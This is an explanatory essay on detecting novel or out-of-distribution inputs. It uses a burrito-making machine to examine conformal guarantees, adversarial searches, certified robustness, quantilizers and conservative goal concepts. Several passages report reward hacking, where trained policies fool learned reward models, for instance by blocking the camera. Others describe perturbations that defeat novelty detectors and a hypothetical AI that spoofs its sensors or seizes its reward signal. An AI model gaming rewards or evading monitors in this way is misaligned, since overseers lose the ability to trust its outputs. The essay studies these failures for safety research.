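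Two methods from 2019 adjust the likelihood for features that have little to do with an image's content. Jie Ren and colleagues divide it by the likelihood under a second model, which learns mainly the background. Joan Serrà and colleagues correct for how easily an image can be compressed, since simple images tend to get high likelihoods. Both methods improved detection in cases where plain likelihood had failed. In effect, both replace a density with a ratio of densities, whose denominator serves as a reference distribution chosen by the designer.

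Better generative models have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, a newer image generator, trained on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture photographs, the model often reconstructed them accurately despite never having trained on them, so its reconstruction error did not indicate novelty. They also trained normalizing flows of different sizes on photographs of faces. Beyond a certain point, the models that fitted faces better were worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

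A less accurate model can make a better detector. If the weight detector uses a model that wrongly puts the normal mean far below zero, it rejects only the heaviest burritos, while an accurate model rejects both the heaviest and the lightest. The inaccurate model therefore catches more strange burritos if they tend to be heavy.

### Do common methods ask the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. Many detectors rely on a classifier trained only to tell normal classes apart. They reject an image if its features are far from those of the training images or if the classifier is unsure which class to choose, but neither criterion directly tests whether the image comes from a different source.

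The simplest experiment used a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. Training did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so dogs ended up with nearly the same features as cats. A detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of only 0.537 on dogs.

To separate the possible causes of failure, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both normal and strange features from four ImageNet networks. Even this "oracle" made errors on the harder test sets, which suggests that the features lacked some of the information needed. Often the information was present but the detector did not use it. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required strange examples, and the best directions for one test set made detection worse on others.

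A detector that treats a classifier's uncertainty as a sign of novelty can make both kinds of error. A normal photograph that shows objects from several classes makes the classifier unsure, while a strange photograph may resemble one class strongly enough to make the classifier confident. Across 14 networks and three test sets, detectors that used the classifier's highest class probability had an average β of 66.5%. Acceptance rates were also high for text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of examples from a data set based on image captions, and between 83% and 88% from one based on questions about Wikipedia.

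The usual remedies helped only partly. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but even the largest left an error that the oracle could not remove. Methods that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters got worse with more normal data, because that uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, whether or not strange instances exist. Adding an "anything else" class worked when the strange examples in training resembled the later ones. A network trained to distinguish keyboards and porcupines from cups and skyscrapers could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

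Balachandran supports the argument with separate evidence. In 19 uncontaminated tests, a classifier given labelled strange examples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. Balachandran adds that some apparent failures come from faulty tests and disappear when someone corrects the tests, as with the memos.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might find information that a linear one misses. *MOOD* (2026) tested this for predictions of material properties and found that a nonlinear classifier did about as well as a linear one. The features were the main obstacle in three of its five tasks, and the detection method was the main obstacle in the other two.

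The argument explains why these detectors fail, but it doesn't imply that they always do, and the 1.3% for plants is a counterexample. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but these would need the same extra assumptions or data about strange instances as any limit on β.

### What a measured β covers

The 65.0% for mislabelled ImageNet images comes from 655 photographs, so its standard error is about 1.9 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 61% to 69%. This interval accounts for random variation among images collected in the same way, but not for differences between sources, which are much larger. When Rozumnyi and colleagues compared test sets, β varied 7 to 11 times as much between sets as between random samples of 655 images from the same set.

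Testing many sources and taking the worst result is more cautious, but it doesn't give an upper limit on β either. For EVA02-L, even with the best detector for each set, the highest β on the 14 earlier test sets was 48.2%. On the fifteenth set, β was 16.8 points higher.

The transfer bound can extend a measured β to a new source only if the designer knows how different that source can be. For a bound based on the 5.8% for OpenImage-O to allow for the 65.0% for the mislabelled ImageNet images, the constant C would have to be at least 11. A designer who had tested only OpenImage-O could not have known that.

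## What a search for accepted instances does to the guarantees

A β measured on one source of strange instances may not hold for another, and a search creates a new source. Suppose the machine now designs burritos itself, trying many candidates and keeping one that the detector accepts. The conformal limit on false rejections and the measured values of β both describe instances drawn at random, not ones selected by a search.

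### The best of many candidates

The weight detector rejects the 5% of normal burritos that weigh less than about 261 grams or more than about 339. Suppose a kitchen makes 100 normal burritos and serves the heaviest. Each has a 2.5% chance of weighing more than 339 grams, so the probability that the heaviest weighs more than that is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 92%. The detector therefore rejects 92% of the burritos the kitchen serves, even though every candidate came from the normal source and α is still 5%.

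Picking the heaviest burrito pushes its score toward the top of the ranking, so the burrito is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. If the search uses the detector, its choices also depend on the examples used to build the detector. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes both problems in protein design, where engineers train a model on known proteins and use its predictions to propose new ones. The proposed proteins depend on the training proteins and come from a different distribution.

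A low β also gives little protection against a search for accepted instances. If the detector accepts each strange candidate with probability 0.1%, a search through 10,000 independent ones finds an accepted one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is above 99.99%. Dividing β by ten makes the search only about ten times longer. To keep the chance of any false acceptance among 10,000 independent candidates below 5%, the designer would need a β of about 0.0005%.

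How much this matters depends on how the machine chooses among accepted candidates. Suppose it tries a million burritos, 1% of them poisoned. About 940,500 normal burritos and 10 poisoned ones pass the detector, so one chosen at random from these has about a 1 in 94,000 chance of being poisoned. If the machine instead takes the cheapest accepted burrito, and the poisoned ones are cheapest, it serves a poisoned one almost every time.

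Real candidates are seldom independent. Near-copies of one recipe tend to pass or fail together, which makes a search less likely to succeed. But a search can use the strangeness score as a guide. The earlier detector accepts a burrito only if ten properties each lie in the middle tenth of their range, so one random candidate in ten billion passes. If the score falls each time one more property is right, a search can get the properties right one at a time, in about ten tries each, or 100 in all.

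The closure algorithm's β of zero survives any search, as long as the true concept belongs to the assumed family.

### Policies that exploit a learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible. When a learned model supplies the reward, training becomes a search for whatever that model scores highly. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained reward models on camera images from three simulated tasks. The images, labeled with the true reward, came from policies at all stages of training, so they included failures as well as successes.

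New policies still found errors in the models:

- A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving, and the model gave it a high reward.
- A robot arm that was supposed to lift an object dropped it while the gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high.
- An arm that was supposed to stack one cube on another blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models helped the walker at first, but its performance soon got worse because none of the models was reliable on the policy's new behavior.

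Xu and Denil added a second network that estimates whether a camera image resembles those the reward model learned from, and set the reward to zero when the image doesn't. This network is a kind of novelty detector, with the labeled images as its normal examples and the policy's recent experience as its unlabeled sample. It learns by the same kind of subtraction that gives β from a clean sample and a mixed one. With this network added, policies for lifting did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

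Other experiments started from successes alone, using 50 or 200 expert demonstrations. The standard method, generative adversarial imitation learning, treats everything the policy does as a failure. As the policy improves, more of these "failures" are really successes, and the classifier has to separate them from the demonstrations by irrelevant details. In the lifting task, the classifier increasingly failed to recognize expert demonstrations it had not trained on, so false rejections rose. Treating the policy's behavior as a mixture of successes and failures prevented this, and the classifier recognized the new demonstrations and rejected a fixed set of failures.

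That set of failures came from elsewhere, so it doesn't show what a policy could find by searching against the finished classifier. The method also needs the share of successes in the mixture. Xu and Denil chose a fixed value by trial and error, usually 50%, although the true share changes as the policy learns. The classifier labeled everything a failure when this value was too low and everything a success when it was too high.

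### Small changes to strange images

A search can defeat an image detector by changing a strange image in ways a person wouldn't notice. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) altered strange images in 40 small steps, each chosen to move the detector's score closer to normal. They changed each pixel by at most a few of its 255 brightness levels.

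They also tested a defense called ROSS. It scores 25 noisy copies of an image, takes the median, and treats the image as more normal if the scores agree. The table gives β at a false rejection rate of 5%, averaged over six sets of strange images, with CIFAR-10 as the source of normal images. The underlying score, GEN, measures how unsure a classifier is about an image.

| Largest change per pixel, in brightness levels | β with GEN alone | β with GEN and ROSS |
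|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 45.8% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 88.1% |

The best defended detector, which used a different underlying score, still had a β of 82.0% at eight levels. These figures may overstate how well the defense works, because the search used the underlying score rather than the full defended score.

Stoica and colleagues also searched in the other direction, altering normal images to make them look strange. With changes of up to eight levels, one common score ranked a random altered normal image as less strange than a random strange one only 28% of the time. The 5% limit on false rejections does not protect against this kind of search.

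### Certified limits around known strange images

A detector that withstands one attack may still fail against another. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) retested two earlier defenses whose developers had reported nearly perfect protection. Against better attacks, three of the four published models had almost no protection.

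Certified detection replaces the attack with a proof. For a given strange image, it calculates a limit on how normal any slightly altered version can look. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) does this with *interval bound propagation*, and Meinke and colleagues build on it:

1. Give each pixel a range, from its value minus 0.01 to its value plus 0.01, where black is 0 and white is 1.
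2. Calculate the highest and lowest possible output of every unit in the network's first layer. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, its output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9.
3. Use these ranges as the inputs to the next layer, and continue to the final score.

The final range contains every score that an allowed change could produce. It may be much wider than necessary, because the calculation treats the inputs to each unit as if they could all take their worst values at once. Meinke and colleagues therefore train a small network, the *discriminator*, to keep its certified limits tight, and combine it with an ordinary classifier. If the discriminator gives an image a probability d of being normal and there are K classes, the combined model's confidence in any class is at most

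d × (K − 1)/K + 1/K.

The two parts performed very differently at a false rejection rate of 5%:

| Detector, normal images and strange images | β, unaltered | β, strongest attack tried | Certified limit on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model, CIFAR-10, house numbers | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Discriminator alone, CIFAR-10, house numbers | 76.9% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Combined model, animals, cars | 0% | 100% | 100% |
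| Discriminator alone, animals, cars | 51.7% | 62.3% | 63.7% |

The combined model's certified limits on confidence are valid but too high to help at this threshold. With ten classes and d at most 0.9, for example, its confidence cannot exceed 91%. If the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images is 80% confidence, that limit doesn't rule out acceptance. The discriminator alone has a useful limit, but it accepts far more unaltered strange images. Meinke and colleagues say that no method they tested gave the combined accuracy and certified β that one would want, and they leave stronger limits to future work.

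Other certificates rely on random noise. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify detectors of any architecture against changes of limited total size. Such certificates can be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which concerns ordinary classifiers, reports that the error rate is usually below 0.1% and that each image requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. At a rate of 0.1%, about ten of every 10,000 certificates a search collects would be wrong.

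All these certificates cover small regions around particular strange images. A search can start from any image and move any distance from it, so it can leave every certified region. Meinke and colleagues considered taking the worst case over all strange images instead. They rejected this as uninformative because a single strange image with high confidence would determine the result, and a search for accepted instances looks for such an image.

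### Conformal methods for chosen inputs

If the designer knows how a search chooses inputs, weights can correct for its choices. In the setting Fannjiang and colleagues call *feedback covariate shift*, training inputs and their labels come from a fixed source, and the training data determine a new distribution from which the next input comes. The rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. In protein design, the label might be how brightly a protein glows.

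For an input x and a data set D, the weight is

v(x; D) = (density of x under the search that D leads to) / (density of x in the training data).

This is the weighting for a changed mix of normal instances, except that the search depends on the data set. Each training example therefore gets its weight from the search that would have resulted if it and the new protein had swapped places. If the calibration examples are kept out of training, the search doesn't depend on them and ordinary weights are enough.

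The method produces an interval for each new protein's label, and at least 90% of the intervals contain the true value. Fannjiang and colleagues tested it on a complete set of 8,192 fluorescent proteins, so they could check every proposal. The intervals contained the true brightness between 90% and 92.4% of the time. But when the search strongly favored high predictions and had few training examples, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness in the data. In a second experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, more than 17% of proposals from the strongest search had infinite intervals, which always contain the true value but don't help in choosing a protein.

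The designer has to know or estimate the densities of both the training source and the search. That is often realistic for proteins, since laboratories create the training sequences by a known random process and engineers write the search themselves. The search must also never propose anything that the training source could not have produced, because the weight would then be infinite. The guarantee limits how often a predicted label is wrong, not how often the detector accepts a strange instance.

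The same weights can restore the limit on false rejections by making the detector more lenient, because a heavily weighted instance cannot get a low p-value. Suppose a search picks a burrito that is 1,000 times as likely under the search as among normal burritos, so its weight is 1,000, and the 999 calibration examples have a total weight of 999. The p-value is then at least 1,000/(999 + 1,000), or about 50%, so a detector with α = 5% accepts the burrito whatever its score.

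Limiting false acceptances requires examples of failures. *CONFHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) aims to certify that a batch of possible drug molecules generated by a model contains at least one *hit*, a molecule that works. It uses known molecules that don't work as calibration examples and calculates a weighted p-value for the hypothesis that every molecule in the batch is a failure too. If the p-value is at most α, it certifies the batch. The chance of certifying a batch with no hit is then at most α, provided that the weights are correct and the relationship between a molecule's structure and its chance of working is the same for calibration and generated molecules.

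The search for the smallest batch that can be certified starts with one molecule and adds more. Trying many batch sizes would normally require a stricter test, but here it doesn't, because the p-values are constructed so that they never rise as the batch grows. If any batch containing only failures passes, the largest such batch must pass too, so one valid test of that largest batch limits the chance of certifying only failures to α.

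This certificate would be weak for burritos, because a batch with one good burrito and 19 poisoned ones meets its standard for passing. It also fails if the search finds a kind of poison absent from the calibration examples.

### Limiting how far the search can go

A designer can also leave the detector alone and limit the search. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor compares the machine's choices with a natural process, such as the one that produced the example burritos. Let b(x) be the probability that the natural process makes burrito x, and f(x) the probability that the machine does. The machine's *bits of unnaturalness* are

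u = max over x of log₂(f(x) / b(x)).

With u bits, no burrito is more than 2ᵘ times as likely as it would be naturally. Suppose that each burrito has a cost c(x), which is never negative. Then

expected cost under f = Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ Σ 2ᵘb(x)c(x) = 2ᵘ × expected cost under b.

The second step replaces each f(x) with its largest allowed value. This requires non-negative costs, because otherwise making a burrito more likely could lower the sum. If the cost is 1 for a harmful burrito and 0 for any other, the bound limits the probability of harm. The bound has the same form as the transfer bound, with the natural process as the reference.

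Taylor starts with a machine that can print only some burritos. If the machine draws from the natural distribution but discards whatever it can't print, then u is −log₂ of the natural probability that a burrito is printable. A learned model of burritos may give every arrangement of atoms some tiny probability, including arrangements that contain harmful nanomachines. If the machine can print only those, it is certain to print one, and u is enormous.

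A *quantilizer*, an agent design Taylor also proposed, keeps u at a chosen level. It ranks the natural process's possible outputs by how well they serve a goal and picks at random from the best fraction q. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was naturally, so picking from the best sixteenth uses 4 bits. A maximizer would always pick the best output, however unlikely it was naturally.

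The kitchen can get the same limit without calculating any probabilities. It lets the natural process make 16 burritos and picks one by any rule. The pick can be harmful only if at least one of the 16 is, and the chance of that is at most 16 times the natural rate. By this measure, a search through 10,000 natural candidates uses log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits.

To calculate this, the designer needs an upper limit on how often the natural process produces harmful burritos. Suppose inspectors examine 999 natural burritos and find none harmful. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of natural burritos are harmful.

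| Bits | Largest increase | Limit on harm after 999 clean inspections | Clean inspections needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% | 59 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.8% | 960 |
| 7 | 128 | 38% | 7,700 |
| 10 | 1,024 | none | 61,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | none | 63 million |

At 10 bits, the formula gives 307%, which is no limit. Each further bit doubles the number of inspections needed. Taylor suggests that a one-in-a-million burrito is unlikely to be dangerous, butterfly effects aside. Inspections could hardly confirm this even if it is true, because one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits.

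The bound requires only normal examples and an inspector who can recognize harm. The designer doesn't have to guess where strange instances lie, because the bound limits how much more likely the search can make them. The limit on false rejections, α, also limits how much the filter adds. If the machine draws natural burritos and discards those the detector rejects, an α of 5% means it keeps at least 95% of them, so the filter adds at most log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits, however poorly the detector performs on strange instances.

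If a machine relies on a learned model of the natural process, that model must be accurate. The earlier model fitted normal data almost perfectly but gave strange instances 0.01% of the total probability. With 10 bits, a search based on it could produce strange instances up to 10% of the time, even if the true process never makes any.

### Bits add up

Probabilities of independent choices multiply, so their bits add. If each of ten burritos uses 4 bits, the sequence of ten uses 40.

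This makes little difference for harms that each burrito causes separately. With the limit of 4.8% per burrito, the expected number of harmful ones among ten is at most 0.48. It matters more for harm that depends on the combination. Suppose ten particular recipes, served in a particular order, would do great damage, and each has a natural probability of 1%. The natural process serves that sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰. A machine with 4 bits per burrito can make each recipe 16 times as likely, and so the sequence about a trillion times as likely. The probability is still only about one in 90 million, but with a longer sequence or more bits per burrito, the increase could be much more than a trillionfold.

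In Taylor's example, a search could choose the distribution f to encode a dangerous message, and many burritos drawn from f would reveal most of it. Taylor proposes limiting the choice of f as well. A natural process might first pick a distribution, such as the burritos made by a cook with particular habits, and then draw every burrito from it. If the search makes no distribution more than 2ᵘ times as likely as this process does, and then draws from the chosen distribution without further selection, the whole sequence uses at most u bits, however many burritos it contains. The designer would then have to know how likely each kind of cook is, which is harder to learn from examples than how likely each burrito is.

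### Objections to the bound

A low limit on unnaturalness can forbid harmless improvements. For example, any new way of making burritos produces arrangements of atoms that the old way almost never produced. Taylor acknowledges that the limit might leave the machine unable to act, and sees no clear way to decide which departures from the old way are safe.

A second problem is *butterfly effects*, the large and unpredictable consequences of small events. Suppose serving a burrito changes the course of history, making it a million units worse half the time and a million units better the other half, so that the average effect is zero. A machine that could predict which burritos do harm would need only one bit to make only harmful ones. The bound would still hold, since the expected harm only doubles from 500,000 to a million, but benefits would no longer offset that harm.

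A commenter on the post makes the related objection that limiting a quantilizer's expected loss doesn't limit how much worse it can do than an agent that acts at random, once gains count as well as losses. The commenter thinks the real reason to use a quantilizer is the expectation that a few extreme actions would be disastrous on a cosmic scale while most of the actions it might take would not. No theorem guarantees that this expectation is correct. The objection is right, and the inspections in the table don't answer it, because they show only that harm is rare, and even a rare harm can dominate the average if it is large enough.

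Another comment suggests testing for butterfly effects by comparing the predicted future if the machine makes a burrito with the predicted future if it doesn't. If the two differ greatly for only some burritos, those are the ones to worry about. If they differ greatly for nearly all of them, the machine can predict butterfly effects, and the bound is not enough.

One commenter also argues that a maximum is harder to exploit than an average such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a burrito with a natural probability of one in a million is catastrophic, and a machine makes it 10% of the time and otherwise follows the natural process. The divergence is only about 1.5 bits, because the average weights the catastrophe by 10%, while the maximum is 16.6 bits.

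### Choosing the limit from data

The bound in terms of u assumes that the search raises the probability of every harmful outcome as much as it can. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate the actual increase. The method starts with a safe policy, whose expected loss is already within a limit α, and an untested optimized policy. For each action, it caps the optimized policy's probability at k times the safe policy's, then rescales the results to sum to one.

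For example, suppose the safe policy makes bean burritos 90% of the time and pork 10%, the optimized policy does the reverse, and k = 2. The cap leaves bean at 10% and lowers pork to 20%. After rescaling, pork has a probability of two thirds, which is 6.7 times its probability under the safe policy, not twice. The bound on bits therefore has to use the larger factor.

The obvious way to choose k, estimating the loss for many values and taking the largest that looks safe, favors estimates that are too low by luck. Suppose 20 policies each cause harm 5% of the time, and a tester tries each on a separate set of 59 cases. Any given policy has just under a 5% chance of showing no harm, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. A tester who picks such a policy and applies the 3/n rule as if it were the only one tested will overstate the confidence in its safety.

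Prinster and colleagues instead raise k step by step from a value that practically reproduces the safe policy. At each step, they reweight the recorded losses to match the capped policy and add an allowance for the next action, as if it were certain to cause the largest possible loss, B. They stop before the total exceeds α. With exact weights, the expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

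where ε measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen cap would change on average if one recorded example were replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 6%. In practice, they approximate the weights, and the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so a particular cap may be worse.

One test of the method used artificial sequences to imitate the search for useful biological molecules. A small language model repeatedly proposed sequences and learned from the results. Sequences that broke certain rules were infeasible, and without a cap on their share, they soon made up more than 80% of the model's proposals. The cap kept the share near the chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

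The method needs correctly recorded losses, and the capped policy can choose only actions the safe policy might also take. The method also assumes that the situations in which the policy acts don't change. A kitchen that calibrated its cap on lunch orders may need to calibrate again if it starts serving breakfast.

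## What the asymmetry means for a goal concept that must exclude strange instances

The burrito machine originally illustrated a proposal to give a machine a *conservative concept* as its goal. Such a concept includes only things much like its positive examples, and the machine may produce only what the concept includes. This goal is safe only if the concept seldom accepts bad outcomes, and positive examples alone put no limit on how often it does.

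### Simple concepts and conservative ones

In Arbital's introductory example, a teacher says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is simple, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "All odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes only nine numbers, and "all primes from 3 to 19" only seven. A list of the four positive examples includes the fewest numbers, but it isn't a simple rule, and a machine that followed it could never produce anything new.

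The simplest rule that fits the examples can be dangerous as a goal. Arbital describes an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. A machine with a simple concept of a smile might turn all matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces, while a conservative concept might require a real human head and real pleasure. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a machine trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, which might make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap. They quote Stuart Russell's explanation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer often pushes the others to extreme values.

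The hope is that a conservative concept of a burrito would exclude poisonous ones without anyone having to list every poison. Arbital extends this idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because people usually make burritos that way, rather than build nanomachines to assemble one. Arbital offers conservatism as one safety measure among several, and nobody has proved that it works.

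*Open-Category Classification* (Turner, 2018) proposes training a classifier to exclude strange instances with a loss that would rise with wrong labels, complexity, and the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known class. If a classifier accepts a single pixel when its brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, is above 200, that share is 55/256, or 21%. The share measures the accepted region under a uniform reference distribution, so keeping it small limits β only for strange instances that are also distributed roughly uniformly.

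Turner quotes Arbital's list of failures that conservatism might prevent:

- *Edge instantiation*: the machine picks an extreme case of the concept, such as the tiny screwdriver.
- *Unforeseen maximum*: the best-scoring option is of a kind the designer never imagined.
- *Context disaster*: a machine that behaved well with few options finds a dangerous one when it gets more.

Arbital also warns that a designer who relies on conservatism to prevent these failures needs a definition without loopholes, because a powerful search may find any loophole. One suggested repair is to treat an outcome as exceptional if it is the only accepted one with some special property, but every outcome the machine plans has at least one special property, which is that the machine planned it.

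### Concepts about causes

Two burritos can look identical to a camera although only one is poisonous. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the causes of the camera image, as the machine models them, rather than around images. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* treats how to do this as an open problem. A machine that learned "strawberry" as a pattern of pixels might satisfy its goal by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam.

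Taylor and colleagues sketch an approach for a machine that should put a sandwich in a room:

1. Put a real sandwich in the room, and record the state G that the machine's model assigns to the world.
2. Learn a function φ that summarizes each state in a few numbers, chosen so that they predict future observations.
3. Score any state S by its closeness to the goal, U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖².

A photograph of a sandwich and a rock of the right weight could produce the same camera image and scale reading as a real sandwich. But moving the camera would reveal the difference, so the predicted observations differ between the two states and φ probably separates them. The approach fails if the machine feeds its own sensors a permanent simulation of a sandwich, because the predictions then match.

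Taylor and colleagues suggest allowing φ to change only slowly. Just before the simulation starts, the machine could still look around and find no sandwich, so φ should be far from φ(G) then. If φ is 10 units away and can move at most 1 unit per step, it is still at least 9 units away when the simulation begins. They call this approach plausible and say it needs both formal and experimental work.

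Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, later proposed a related test. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. The designer first finds the normal reason why the observations look as if the diamond is still there, then checks whether that reason applies to a new case. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that this may be easier than eliciting latent knowledge in general, because failed tampering attempts may leave evidence across several sensors, but calls the suggestion quite speculative.

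In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks but none that worked for every model and task. Mechanistic anomaly detectors also learn what is normal from trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for instance, defines an anomalous mechanism as one absent from a trusted set. A conformal threshold would limit how often such a detector flags a normal mechanism, but not how often it misses an anomalous one.

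### A toxin that the scan doesn't show

If a conformal detector with α = 5% decides which burritos count as fulfilling the goal, it rejects, on average, at most 5% of good burritos from the original source. This limits the loss of usefulness, but safety requires a limit on how many bad burritos the detector accepts, which the guarantee does not provide.

Taylor and colleagues consider conformal guarantees insufficient because even one error could be highly undesirable. They are discussing classifiers with several possible labels, where the designer could at least require a stricter error rate. With only positive examples, a stricter α makes the problem worse because it raises the threshold, so the detector accepts more instances of every kind.

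Suppose some burritos contain a toxin that doesn't change the scan. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes faulty readings, which change only the reading, from changes in the underlying mechanism, which can affect everything further along the causal chain. The toxin is a change in the burrito itself, and its first visible effect is on the health of whoever eats it. If toxic burritos otherwise resemble normal ones, a detector that accepts 95% of good burritos also accepts 95% of toxic ones. Each way of limiting β deals with this toxin differently.

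The closure algorithm accepts no bad burritos if the true concept belongs to a known family of concepts. That condition can't hold here, because a safe burrito and an unsafe one can have the same scan, so no set of scans matches "safe to eat". A larger family doesn't help. Even a detector that accepted only scans identical to its examples would accept a toxic burrito whose scan matched one of them. A concept defined over causes rather than scans could exclude the toxin, but only if the machine's model represents the toxin and something in its data, such as a record of who fell ill, distinguishes toxic burritos from safe ones.

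The transfer bound is valid only if the constant C is large enough. Since 95% of toxic burritos fall inside the accepted region, any valid C gives a limit of at least 95%, whatever reference distribution the designer chose. A designer who calculates a limit of 1% has assumed too small a C and could not discover the mistake from the scans.

**Samples of strange outcomes.** Suppose a tenth of an unlabelled batch is toxic, but the batch's scans have the same distribution as those of clean burritos. The smallest π that fits the data is zero, so the designer might conclude that the batch is safe. If a doctor reports that π is 10%, subtraction gives the correct β of 95%. But every threshold on the score rejects good and toxic burritos at the same rate, so the kitchen needs a new measurement to tell them apart. A designer of a more powerful machine may also have no samples of the worst outcomes,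 either because they have never happened or because even one would be unacceptable.

A bounded search can limit the risk of a toxic burrito even though the scan doesn't show the toxin. A machine that picks one of 16 naturally made burritos serves a toxic one at most 16 times as often as the natural process would. But the bits of unnaturalness must be measured on whole burritos, not scans. A machine that assembles burritos to match typical scans could have zero bits of unnaturalness in its scans and still put the toxin in every burrito. Conservative planning would help, because buying ingredients and cooking them leaves the unmeasured properties to roughly the same process that produced the examples. The designer still needs evidence from something other than the scan that the process rarely causes harm.

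### Is this only a classifier with a heavy penalty?

A commenter on Arbital's article asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false acceptances. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote Taylor and colleagues' paper, replied that every classifier tries to avoid false acceptances in some sense. The difficulty is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designer doesn't know about, so the machine lacks the information to tell what the designer meant.

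A later commenter concludes that the article roughly describes a simple classifier for which false acceptances cost much more than false rejections. The proposed loss, in the terms used here, is

100(1 − λ) × false acceptance rate + (1 − λ) × false rejection rate + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the weight on simplicity.

Yudkowsky's point about ambiguous data also applies to this formula if the false acceptance rate is measured on the training data. Suppose the machine has five good burritos and five other objects, none of them toxic. "Looks like a burrito" and "looks like a burrito and contains no toxin" both classify all ten correctly, so the penalty multiplies a false acceptance rate of zero for both rules. The first rule is simpler, so it wins whether the penalty is 100 or a million. The penalty matters only if the designer adds bad examples or estimates false acceptances under some other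 distribution, as Turner's volume term does. The commenter who proposed the formula acknowledges that conservative concepts may still differ from it by using methods that detect ambiguity.

### Christiano's two cases

Christiano (2016) objects that the proposal conflates two problems. In the first, the designers hope that the machine will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intend. Christiano feels hopeless about this problem. In the second, the designers define a burrito as whatever some evaluation process would approve, given enough time, and only want the machine to avoid mistakes. Conservatism needs no special work here, because if "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a machine rewarded for approved burritos will learn that concept and make only definite burritos.

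Yudkowsky found this puzzling because extending a concept cautiously from examples seems much easier than defining an ideal judge of burritos. Such a judge might miss poisons its builders didn't know about, and the machine might seize control of the reward signal instead of making burritos.

Christiano answered that much depends on how powerful the judge must be. If the judge evaluates only 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each one as the machine used to make it, and the average resources used per burrito rise by only half. Christiano thought that a judge modestly more powerful than the machine would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain. He said the biggest open problem in the approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

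Extra computing power doesn't help a judge find the unseen toxin if the judge has only the scan. A judge who can follow the health of the people who ate the burritos would find it, but perhaps too late. If the machine starts making only toxic burritos and the judge checks 1% at random, people eat 99 of them on average before the first check. This may be acceptable if the toxin causes a mild stomach ache, but not if it is lethal. Christiano's argument therefore applies best when the judge can recognize harm and the machine can make its early mistakes in a setting where they do no damage.

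### The radioactive burrito and paralysis

In Armstrong's thought experiment, all the example burritos are radioactive and the machine can no longer get radioactive ingredients. Every burrito it can ordinarily make has a natural probability of zero, so its unnaturalness is infinite. Suppose the designers respond by giving the machine more options. Some of the example burritos contained bits of tin foil, so the learned distribution allows some metal. The machine could then fill a burrito with nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon-12 until the proportion of radioactive carbon-14 matches the examples. By the formula, this option makes the machine's behavior more natural.

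Taylor answered that burritos containing nanomachines would be very unnatural, since natural ones contain none. Armstrong agreed but pointed out that the model doesn't rule them out entirely, as it does all the ordinary burritos. He conceded that there might have been a better example.

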